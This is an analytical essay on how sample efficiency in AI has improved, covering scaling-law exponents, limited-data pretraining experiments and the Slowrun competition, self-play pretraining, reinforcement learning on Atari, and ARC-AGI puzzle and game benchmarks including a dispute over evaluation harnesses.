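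Suppose a new method matches the old one on a billion tokens but has a β of 0.35, a quarter higher than Chinchilla's 0.28. An experiment at that scale would show no improvement. On 10 trillion tokens, the new method would match the old one on 100 trillion, a tenfold gain, and on 100 trillion the gain would be about eighteenfold. With a β of one half, the gain at 10 trillion tokens would be roughly 1,400-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues cite theory that one half is the highest β this kind of step-by-step training can guarantee, and they urge future methods to raise both β and the matching exponent for model size.

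The best evidence that a new architecture can change a scaling slope comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, the usual design for language models before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and small transformers to the same error and found that the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at an easy target and 29 times as much at a harder one. Extending the two fitted lines gives a gap of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs and 352-fold at the scale of 2023's. The 352-fold figure deserves some caution, because the models had at most about 29 million weights and small errors in a slope become large when the line is extended over many orders of magnitude. The experiment also measured compute efficiency, so it doesn't show that the data exponent changed.

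Most other improvements look like constant factors. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer and undid four refinements researchers had added since 2017, and the slope hardly changed. Most single refinements saved less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped. All the changes from LSTM to modern transformer together gave a 7.9-fold gain on small models, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. A forecast that reaches a hundredfold gain by combining the separate gains of several promising tricks is therefore probably too high.

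Kim and colleagues also found that all their recipes had data exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and nearly the same floor. When two recipes share an exponent and a floor, the better one needs less data by the same factor at every scale, and the ratio of their constants determines that factor. But after they tuned the penalty on large weights, loss fell with model size at an exponent of about 1, three times Chinchilla's 0.34. So training choices can change the size exponent, but the data exponent, which the forecast needs, stayed about the same.

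Patel concludes from his calculation that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether". That could mean a curve with a different slope, or one with the same slope and a much smaller constant. Frank found that children's word learning speeds up with experience while small language models' learning does not, which hints that the human curve is steeper. If it is, copying whatever people do would help a model that reads trillions of tokens more than any comparison at a child's scale would suggest.

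### What prediction error leaves out

The law predicts loss, which isn't valuable in itself. With the refit constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. In terms of probability, even a thousandfold free gain looks trivial. The model assigns the correct next token a probability of about 13.9% (geometric mean). A tenfold free gain would raise that to 14.6%, a thousandfold gain to 15.5%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%.

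Small differences in loss go with large differences in what models can do. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights, used about the same compute as Chinchilla but trained on only 300 billion tokens. The refit formula predicts losses a little over 1% apart for the two models, yet on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that rebalancing model size and training data in this way was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, depending on the size of the model. Part of Chinchilla's lead came from other changes to its training, but a gain equivalent to a few times the compute can still add several points to an exam score.

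The improvement was uneven, though. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Three of those call for careful multi-step reasoning, and Chinchilla was the smaller model, trained on four times more data. Four subjects are too few to prove anything, but they are a reason to doubt that adding data and increasing model size improve the same abilities whenever they reduce loss by the same amount.

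The percentages of reducible error are even less certain, because nobody knows the value of the error floor, E. Fitted to the same runs, the additive law gives E as 0.45 and Videau and colleagues' coupled law gives 0.03. They warn against taking the lower value literally, since none of their runs was large enough to reach the floor. Under the coupled law, a tenfold gain cuts reducible error by about 15 to 21% instead of 30%, but there is more reducible error to begin with. The conversion to compute and years avoids this problem because it doesn't use E.

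That conversion has a different weakness. It rates a new learner by how much compute the old kind of model would need to match its loss, which assumes that models with equal loss have similar abilities. But abilities can improve in ways that pretraining loss doesn't measure. Gundlach and colleagues mention an estimate that training models to reason at length before answering was worth about ten times the pretraining compute, though each answer then took much more compute to produce. An algorithm that learned quickly from a supervisor's corrections might be similar. It could be only slightly better at predicting web text but far better at the work employers pay people to do.

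The conversion also treats all training data as one pool, but some skills have few examples to learn from, and buying more chips doesn't add any. A language may have only ten million words of recorded text, a rare disease may have only two hundred published cases, and only one firm may handle insurance claims in a particular way. Extra compute is a poor substitute for examples of these skills, so an algorithm that learned a thousand times as much from each example would do things that the old trend would not reach in any plausible number of years. Developers can pay experts to write examples of common office work, where one batch serves millions of users, but they have much less reason to do so for a task that only forty people perform.

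## How far learning from limited text has improved

Researchers can measure progress in sample efficiency by fixing the amount of training text and letting compute grow. In the best results so far, a model learns as much from a small collection of text as it would from five to thirteen times more text with standard training. These experiments used collections thousands of times smaller than a frontier training set. They also used a great deal of extra compute, and gains that depend on extra compute leave no compute overhang.

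### One small collection, unlimited compute

Kim and colleagues limited training data to 200 million tokens of web text, about as much language as a person takes in by adulthood. They compared training recipes by the models' loss on web text not used in training.

The simplest way to spend more compute on a fixed text is to train on it repeatedly. With a model of 300 million weights, this lowered the loss at first, but the loss then rose because the model was overfitting, or memorizing its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. Larger models also overfit. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million, and making the model ten times larger never lowered the loss by as much as 0.1. The best loss from this standard recipe was 3.75.

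The first improvement was a much stronger penalty on large weights. In weight decay, the training program shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if the text keeps pushing it up. Developers usually set the strength of this penalty to 0.1. Kim and colleagues found that the best setting was 0.8 for a model with 150 million weights and 3.2 for models with 600 million or more. Once they had tuned it, larger models always did better, and the loss followed a simple curve:

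L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Here N is the number of weights in billions. An infinitely large model would therefore reach 3.43, which the standard recipe could match only with 2.29 times as much text. For the largest model trained, the factor was already 2.09.

The second improvement was ensembling. The researchers trained several models of the same size on the same text, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the text, and averaged the models' predictions. Three models with 300 million weights each reached a lower loss together than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of unlimited size. One explanation, from earlier theory, is that text usually contains several clues to what comes next, and a single model tends to learn only one if that is enough, while separately trained models learn different ones. In keeping with this, the best ensembles came from models trained for twice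 as long with half the weight decay, which made each model overfit more but improved the average.

If both the number of models in the ensemble and their size grow without limit, the estimated loss is 3.17, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it. That figure is an extrapolation from curves fitted to the limits of other fitted curves. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion weights each, matched the standard recipe with 3.75 times as much text. The estimated gain stayed above five in repeat experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens.

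Nobody could use the full recipe on a frontier training set today. Its rule of doubling the training time implies sixteen passes over the data for each of the five models, or eighty in total. With the same ratio of weights to tokens, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would require 105 trillion weights per model. Training all five would take nearly 10^30 FLOP, thousands of times more than a run of 10^26 FLOP.

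Running the final model can take much less compute than training it. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models write new text without any prompt, then trained one new model of 300 million weights on a mixture of the real and generated text. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the student's was 3.36, and the best ordinary model of the student's size reached 3.57. The student thus kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the ordinary model at an eighth of the ensemble's size. Even a student trained on the output of a single model of its own size reached about 3.43, which is surprising because the generated text contains no information that wasn't in the original. They cite a theory that this is hidden ensembling, in which the student combines what its teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start.

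The lower loss also led to better results on three multiple-choice tests of everyday physics and school science. The best ensemble scored 9% higher than the best model trained without the stronger penalty, and the best distilled model scored about 7% higher than an ordinary model of its size. Kim and colleagues ran these tests only after choosing their recipes, so they can't have tuned the recipes to the tests.

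### Slowrun

In February 2026 the research company Q Labs turned this kind of experiment into a public competition, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Every entrant gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss wins. Entrants in the unlimited track can use up to 64 Nvidia H100 chips for seven days.

Q Labs built the opening entry on Kim and colleagues' findings, using a single model with 2.7 billion weights, a weight decay of 1.6 and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorizing. Training took 47 minutes on eight chips, cost about $12, and was about 2.4 times as sample-efficient as ordinary training. By 19 March, three weeks later, Q Labs reported a tenfold gain from an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion weights each, which matched what a standard model would learn from a billion tokens.

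That gain took a lot of compute. The record of 19 March used sixteen chips for about 44 hours, or 704 chip-hours. According to Q Labs, an hour on eight chips is a hundred times the compute of the single-pass baseline, so the record used nearly 9,000 times the baseline's compute. A developer who instead collected ten times as much text might also want a model ten times larger, and would then need a hundred times the baseline's compute. The Slowrun method used about ninety times that amount.

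The latest result comes from a June 2026 paper by Q Labs researchers and a collaborator at Princeton. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reduces the compute needed for an ensemble by saving many models from each training run. Every two passes over the text, the researchers raise the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of text changes the weights, and then lower it again. The high rate moves the model out of the solution it had settled into, the low rate lets it settle into another, and they save a copy each time. After a few cycles, they also train each new copy to imitate the one before it. At the end, they use a small amount of text they had set aside to decide how much weight each copy gets in the average.

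The method needed about 56 passes to match an ensemble of separately trained models that had used 256. With 256 passes, it raised the gain in sample efficiency from about tenfold to twelvefold, and with 960 passes, the gain reached 12.9-fold. Going from 256 to 960 passes took nearly four times as much compute and increased the gain by about 8%.

Mandal and colleagues also report a gain of about sixteenfold, measured by accuracy on the same three tests that Kim and colleagues used. This figure is much less reliable because average accuracy rose only from 64.4% for the ordinary ensemble to 66.0% for the largest version of their method, while the standard error on each test was 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points. On the everyday-physics test, the version with 960 passes scored slightly lower than the one with 256.

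The Slowrun multiples and Kim and colleagues' 5.17 use different baselines. Kim and colleagues' standard recipe already goes through the text several times, while Slowrun's baseline model reads it once, so Slowrun's tenfold gain includes the easy benefit of repetition. Slowrun contestants also see their score on the same test text after each attempt, and over many entries they can end up tuning their methods to it.

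No one has shown that the gains survive at a much larger scale. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves imply that they would, but their largest dataset was about a ten-thousandth the size of a frontier training set. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (October 2026), a follow-up that borrows from the Slowrun setup, uses 25 million to 400 million tokens.

### Cheap text and expensive expertise

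These experiments treat web text as scarce, but a frontier developer can still get it cheaply. Examples of skilled work are expensive. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, the companies that supply expert-written examples and grading tasks earn billions of dollars a year. An algorithm that learns five times as much from general web pages would not obviously reduce that spending.

Frontier developers also balance model size and data in the opposite way to Slowrun. Chinchilla's rule is about 20 tokens per weight. The 18-billion-weight ensemble had 180 weights per token, 3,600 times as many as the rule suggests. Frontier developers train on up to a hundred times more text than the rule suggests for their model's size, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* notes, because smaller models are cheaper to run. A method that works only for enormous models on tiny collections of text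 would not help them much.

The best reply is another experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used specialized text and a model that had already finished pretraining. They continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an openly available model from Meta, on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical text. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Mathematical text | Average accuracy |
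|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0 | 24.3% |
| Usual settings | 4 billion tokens | 30.6% |
| Smaller batches | 4 billion tokens | 34.5% |
| Smaller batches and repeated passes | 4 billion tokens | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 4 billion tokens | 40.6% |
| Usual settings | 73 billion tokens | 39.2% |

They describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. The comparison is generous, because they improved the settings for the small collection but kept the original ones for the large collection. Smaller batches alone added about four points on 4 billion tokens and might well have helped on 73 billion too. Strong weight decay, the main finding of the pretraining experiments, didn't help here.

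Still, the experiment suggests that at least repetition and ensembling work on narrower material. But its four billion tokens of mathematics are far more than a developer gets by paying a few hundred experts for worked examples, and neither Kim and colleagues nor the Slowrun entrants trained on such examples.

### Pretraining without human data

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can generate useful training data from nothing. They trained two small transformers together, starting from random weights. One network, the generator, writes short computer programs, and the other, the learner, learns to predict the programs' output one byte at a time. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a very simple computer that can in principle carry out any calculation. Its few instructions move along a strip of memory, change the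 values there, repeat steps, and read or write a byte.

Cowsik and colleagues gave the generator a high reward only for programs that extend what the learner has been learning. To score a program, they calculated how training on its output would change the learner's weights and compared this change with the direction in which the weights had recently been moving. Output that the learner has already mastered causes almost no change, and random noise causes changes in unrelated directions, so neither earns a high reward. Rewarding output for being hard to predict would fail, because noise is the hardest to predict and contains nothing to learn.

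The learner was then tested, with no further training, on web text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA. Its predictions improved steadily as self-play used more compute. On text, tenfold more compute cut the reducible loss by about a quarter, a faster improvement than published results show for models trained directly on text. But the loss it was approaching was higher than theirs, so the faster improvement doesn't mean it predicted text as well as they did.

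When the team drew programs at random instead of training a generator to write them through self-play, predictions improved much more slowly. The team found no program among 164 million random ones that produced the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, but the trained generator had written one by round 512. Models trained on strings from artificial grammars did better than the self-play models on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

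To explain the results, Cowsik and colleagues split the data term of the Chinchilla formula in two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

D_c is the amount of information specific to the world the data come from, such as names, spellings and facts. D_u is the amount of general structure found in many kinds of data, such as copying, repetition and nesting. C and γ play the same roles as B and β. Self-play can increase only D_u. In most of the cases they could compare, self-play improved predictions at a rate similar to ordinary training, so they cautiously suggest that learning general structure accounts for an important part of what models gain from more real data.

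If that is right, compute could replace some of the text that models now need, though it could not supply the facts in that text. The evidence is thin. The rate for DNA was 0.435, against published values of 0.01 to 0.06, so the match is far from universal. The team chose training settings by checking the loss on real text and DNA, which let a little information about that data into the training. All the models had fewer than 25 million weights, making them smaller than GPT-2, the 2019 model that NanoGPT imitates.

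In an appendix that comes closer to measuring sample efficiency, Cowsik and colleagues trained a self-play model on real data and compared it with a model that started from random weights. The self-play model finished learning environmental sounds after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million, and images after 421 million instead of 588 million. But each dataset held only about 150 million tokens, which the models went through repeatedly. The self-play model therefore needed less training, but the results don't show that it needed fewer recordings or pictures. By the end, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably. Self-play had a budget of 34 billion tokens, about a hundred times what it saved on sounds and images together, although one self-play model can be the starting point for many training runs.

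*PRECOCIAL* (2026), from Cornell University and Cisco Research, has a language model repeatedly rewrite the program that generates the artificial data. A small transformer trained first on data from the resulting programs needed 9 to 33% less training on real text or code than one trained first on data from human-designed programs to reach the same prediction error. This figure, too, leaves out the computation used to search for the programs.

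### Whether frontier models learn from less

In his June 2026 essay, Patel doubted that developers had made much progress on sample efficiency in the last few years. He thought models had improved mainly because developers had added more and better data and spent compute on producing it. As evidence, he cited an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed models by only four months. He argued that a competitor can collect training data by recording a closed model's answers to its questions, but can't discover the model's architecture or training tricks that way. If those tricks were driving progress, he thought, catching up would take longer.

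The argument doesn't settle the question, because competitors have other ways to catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three for companies with less compute: developing better algorithms and data themselves, replicating the leaders' innovations, and training on the output of the leaders' models. The four-month lag doesn't show how much each contributes. If competitors rely mainly on the leaders' outputs, a leader could still have a better learning algorithm. Suppose it found one that needed a tenth as much data. Competitors could train on the resulting model's answers and stay only a few months behind without ever learning the algorithm.

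Measuring how much less compute later models need to match an earlier model has a similar problem. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the compute needed might fall as fast as sixtyfold a year. A commenter replied that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. It is easier to reduce the compute needed when the earlier model used it inefficiently, and the commenter expected the estimate without those two models to be close to earlier ones.

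Patel's podcast later published a direct test, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. The study took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from a far larger web crawl, filtered by a program trained to pick out text that improves a model's performance. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so the study scored every model on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice.

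Over six years, with 10^19 FLOP of training compute, the newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12.0-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year. The newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold, or about 1.24-fold a year. The gains overlapped, so together they reduced it about 15-fold (1.57-fold a year) rather than the 44-fold that multiplying them would give.

The study didn't directly separate savings in tokens from savings in compute, but its way of counting compute limits how large the token savings could be. It calculated compute as 6ND, or six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so an algorithm that did fewer operations per weight would show no gain. A recipe could score better for its compute only by getting more out of each token or each weight. If newer recipes use weights at least as well as older ones, and scores follow the scaling law, then recipes became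 at most 3.7 times as sample-efficient in six years. At that maximum rate of 1.24-fold a year, closing even a fifty-fold gap with people would take about 18 years.

A developer can also train on less text if the text is better, but this doesn't improve the learner. Progress from better text may be limited, because most of these collections are selected from the same crawl of the web, and there is only so much poor text to remove.

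The test was small and covered only public recipes. Its largest runs used a ten-millionth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run, and many recipe changes were meant to keep much larger runs stable, according to the study. Better filtering may also matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor text as well as good. Anson Ho and colleagues' estimate of threefold progress a year, which the study cites for comparison, has a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 64. The results support Patel's view that data mattered more than model design in small-scale pretraining, but they don't rule out larger private gains at a frontier company.

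### Many small steps, and what they cost

Slowrun keeps a dated record of every improvement, so it can be used to check whether gains come all at once. In the track limited to an hour on eight chips, entrants set nineteen new records between 27 February and 26 April, lowering the loss from 3.402 to 3.195. The largest single improvement was 0.027, about an eighth of the total. The changes included shuffling the text before every pass, averaging recent versions of the weights, and running some layers of the network several times.

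Interpolating between Q Labs' figures puts the final loss at about 5.5 times the baseline's sample efficiency, up from 2.4 times for the opening entry. Training time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes, so most of this twofold gain would make existing chips more productive. However, some of the gain came from bringing the opening entry up to date. One early record, for example, used SwiGLU, a component already common in published models. Progress also slowed quickly. The first five records, set within a week, achieved as much as the next fourteen, which took nearly eight weeks.

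Entrants in the unlimited track improved more, mostly by using more chips. The table lists some of the track's records, with chip-hours calculated from the reported running times.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Loss | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One model | 3.402 | 6 |
| 27 February | Eight models averaged | 3.264 | 54 |
| 7 March | Each model also imitates the one before | 3.126 | 128 |
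| 19 March | Larger models, more repeated layers | 3.045 | 704 |
| 31 March | Twenty models, better averaging | 3.024 | 1,470 |
| 23 April | More models, several small changes | 3.001 | 2,176 |

Averaging eight models gave the largest improvement, about a third of the total, and it came on the second day. Researchers have used ensembles for decades, so this was hardly a breakthrough. After 7 March, a seventeenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by less than averaging had. Kim and colleagues' fivefold gain also came from methods older than language models. Tuning the penalty on large weights and ensembling each account for a bit more than a doubling.

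AI agents can already do some of this work. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods but struggled to come up with new ideas.

Kim and colleagues think the success of such old methods suggests that easy gains remain, because researchers largely stopped working on learning from limited text once the web gave them plenty. They suggest trying different training objectives and network designs. A large gain from one of those would be quite different from the Slowrun records so far. Slowrun entrants more than quadrupled the sample efficiency of the opening entry within two months, but they did it by using about 350 times as much compute.

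## How far learning by trial and error has improved

Developers teach many skills by reinforcement learning, where an "example" can mean either a task or an attempt at one. If a model makes 1,000 attempts at each of 500 tasks, it has learned from either 500 examples or 500,000. Experts' time goes into the tasks and compute into the attempts, so a method that needed a tenth as many attempts would need roughly a tenth as much compute. The limited-text methods, by contrast, saved data by using more compute. The benefit depends on how much compute reinforcement learning takes. If it takes half of a developer's training compute, even reducing that to zero would only double the amount of training the developer could do.

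### What one attempt teaches

Dwarkesh Podcast's figure of hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task is for GRPO (group relative policy optimization). This method scores a group of attempts at the same task, then makes those above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Each attempt gets a single score, however long it is. A 5,000-token report that fails because of one wrong date scores the same as one that is wrong throughout, and the score doesn't show which tokens were at fault.

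Suppose a model has to convert an old contract into a tidy Word file. The result depends on ten formatting choices with two options each, and the checker only reports whether the whole file passes. A random guess has a one in 1,024 chance of passing. Each failure rules out only one combination, so a model that never repeated itself would need about 500 attempts on average. A supervisor who marked each of the ten choices right or wrong would reveal the right combination after one attempt. Identifying that combination takes ten bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The supervisor's marks provide all ten bits, compared with about 0.0014 from the checker's first failure report.

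A real model starts out better than guessing. If it already makes each choice correctly 90% of the time, about 35% of its attempts pass, so it needs about three attempts per success instead of 1,000. The number of attempts needed therefore depends heavily on what the model could do beforehand. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no success at all. Every attempt in the group then gets the same score, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing. Patel says this is why developers need so many worked examples from experts, which raise the chance of success enough for trial and error to begin.

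A written correction could let a model learn from far fewer attempts, because it identifies the mistake and often the rule behind it. In self-distillation, one way to train on corrections, the model answers again with the correction in its prompt, and training then makes the improved answer more likely without the correction. This works only if the model can already understand the correction through in-context learning. Self-distillation also teaches wrong corrections as readily as right ones, whereas a program that checks answers against known results rarely accepts a wrong answer.

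AI companies publish few figures on how many attempts their models need per task, so the best public evidence of improvement comes from games and puzzles.

### Atari games in two hours

Video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, became the standard test of reinforcement learning after DeepMind introduced its deep Q-network, or DQN, between 2013 and 2015. DQN started with random weights, received only the screen and the score, and learned to estimate how many points each joystick move would eventually bring. It trained on up to 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second.

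The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 decisions per game, about two hours of play. Researchers scale the scores so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero and compared it with DQN on the benchmark's 26 games.

| Agent | Frames per game | Playing time | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 39 days | 2.20 | 0.959 |
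| EfficientZero | 400,000 | about 2 hours | 1.904 | 1.160 |

EfficientZero was the first agent to beat the human player on both mean and median score after two hours of play. It did better than the human in 14 of the 26 games and worse in the other 12, so very high scores in a few games must account for much of the mean.

A 500-fold saving between 2015 and 2021 is about 2.8-fold a year, compared with at most 1.24-fold a year from newer recipes in small-scale pretraining. But part of the saving came from overestimating how much data the early methods needed. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency in deep reinforcement learning for Atari* (2020) found that an existing method could match its usual results in games such as Pong and Hero with 5 to 10% of the data it was thought to need. The existing method was also as sample-efficient as newer methods that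 were more complicated and took much more computation. Researchers had trained on 200 million frames because frames were easy to generate, and nobody had tried hard to use fewer. If DQN's data needs were overestimated by as much, the true gain was nearer 25- to 50-fold.

The improvement came in steps, and several groups contributed. DQN already stored old frames and trained on them again, and later agents reused each frame much more often. EfficientZero added planning with a world model, a network that learns to predict the result of each move, so the agent can try out sequences of moves without playing them. Its paper lists six earlier methods tested under the same two-hour limit. In 2023 BBF, short for "bigger, better, faster", also passed the average human score. It used much larger networks than earlier agents and did not plan with a world model.

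These gains had little effect outside games. Each agent began with random weights and learned one game, so learning Pong did not help it learn Hero. The methods also used extra computation to reduce the number of frames they needed, though a simulated console generates frames with very little computation. Needing less experience would have been valuable in robotics, where experience is slow and expensive to collect, but a robot's surroundings are much harder to predict than an Atari screen. The approach is also hard to apply to language models. GRPO normally discards its rollouts after using them, because it learns from what the current model does, and nobody has a simulator of an accounts office that is as fast and exact as a simulated console.

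A jump in sample efficiency doesn't necessarily spread. The Atari researchers achieved a gain within the range that forecasters hope for, but it didn't spread beyond Atari because the data it saved was already easy to collect.

### Puzzles with a few examples

The longest public record of AI learning from a handful of examples comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, which is close to Patel's definition. A puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle in the first version and 300 seconds in the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize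 Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests.

In 2020 the best competition entry solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The 2024 record of 53.5% came from test-time training, which briefly trains the model's weights on a puzzle's own demonstrations, usually with altered copies of them, before the model answers. Nvidia's team won the 2025 competition, which used the second version of the puzzles, with a score of 24%. The team combined test-time training with artificial puzzles in a model of 4 billion weights. At about the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3 instead reasoned at length about each puzzle without changing their weights.

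The best commercial models now score 98.5% on the first version and up to 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page, which has entries up to November 2026. But the foundation suspects that heavy practice explains much of this. Because a program can check the answers, a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation cites Google's Gemini 3, which used ARC's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although its prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or the code. If a model has seen millions of similar puzzles, solving a new one from three demonstrations is weak evidence that it learns quickly in general.

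Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) shows how far specialised practice can take a much smaller model. The company trained a transformer with 75 million weights from scratch on only ARC data, including the demonstrations from the test puzzles but not the answers. Because they had few examples, the researchers made more by recolouring, rotating, reflecting and enlarging the grids. They also gave the model each cell's coordinates so that it didn't have to work out the layout. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip.

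The model solved about 76% of the first version's public puzzles but about 17% of the second version's, where eight models together reached 22%. Its sample efficiency came mostly from what its designers knew about the puzzles, such as the fact that rotating a grid doesn't change the rule. Developers can't build in that kind of knowledge for every office task.

### Unfamiliar games

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player has at most five keys, an undo command and the ability to select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out by experiment. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The foundation publishes 25 games and keeps 110 private, using half of the private games to test commercial models.

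The score measures how many actions a model needs compared with a person. If a typical tester finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 20, the model gets a quarter of the credit, because the foundation squares the ratio. The test stops once the model has taken five times as many actions as a typical person. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched people on the easy first level of every six-level game and then got stuck would score about 5%.

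| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on private games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | official |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | official |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | official |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not stated |
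| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not stated |

A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what the model remembers between moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer. The scores from October and November are probably not comparable with 62.7%, because the same results page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its Provider Adapter score.

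Not everyone scores 100% on these games. The foundation accepted a game if at least two of ten testers could finish it the first time they saw it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI noticed that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model had to work out the game again at each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized old material. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

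Chollet accepted the point in part. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The article also says Claude models may already have had such features in the official test, which would make the July scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 an unfair comparison.

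The effect was even larger for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the highest reasoning effort, the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Remembering its earlier work therefore raised the model's score more than reasoning harder at each move.

A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. The harness's designers had seen a few of the public games when they built it, and the foundation concluded that strategies written for particular games don't transfer to others. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show that a high public score can mean little.

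The harness can't explain the whole rise, though. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which come from the same company, the score under the provider-neutral test rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about eight weeks. With better memory, Astra also did far better on the private games than Sol had done on the easier public ones.

### Practice or quicker learning

A developer could have raised its scores by generating thousands of similar games and training on them. The foundation warned of this when it released the benchmark, and outsiders can't check whether it happened. The foundation tried to make such training less useful by keeping the private games different from the public ones and by requiring each game to be new. The designers counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

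Scores on the older tests don't predict scores on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 81.7% on the second, but 2.55% on the third in November. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89.0%, 57.5% and 0.42%. Learning to solve static puzzles didn't teach these models to explore. The highest scores on the games come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have both the strongest general models and the most money for targeted practice, so the ranking doesn't show whether general ability or targeted practice explains their lead.

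Records of play give some evidence that the models learn better. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to list objects, rules, coordinates and unfinished plans. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and checked its predictions against what happened. EfficientZero trained a network to do a similar job, whereas Astra built its model of the game in notes and code within a single session, without changing its weights.

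With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest effort used fewer actions than the typical tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By ARC Prize's measure, it needed about half as much experience as a person. ARC Prize found an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as people do. It had expected models to explore wastefully even when they won. The pattern helps explain why scores rose so fast, because a moderate improvement in reasoning can turn many failures into near-perfect scores within a few months.

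Astra's run saved experience but was expensive. It cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while the foundation paid testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. These prices are a poor measure of how much computation the run used.

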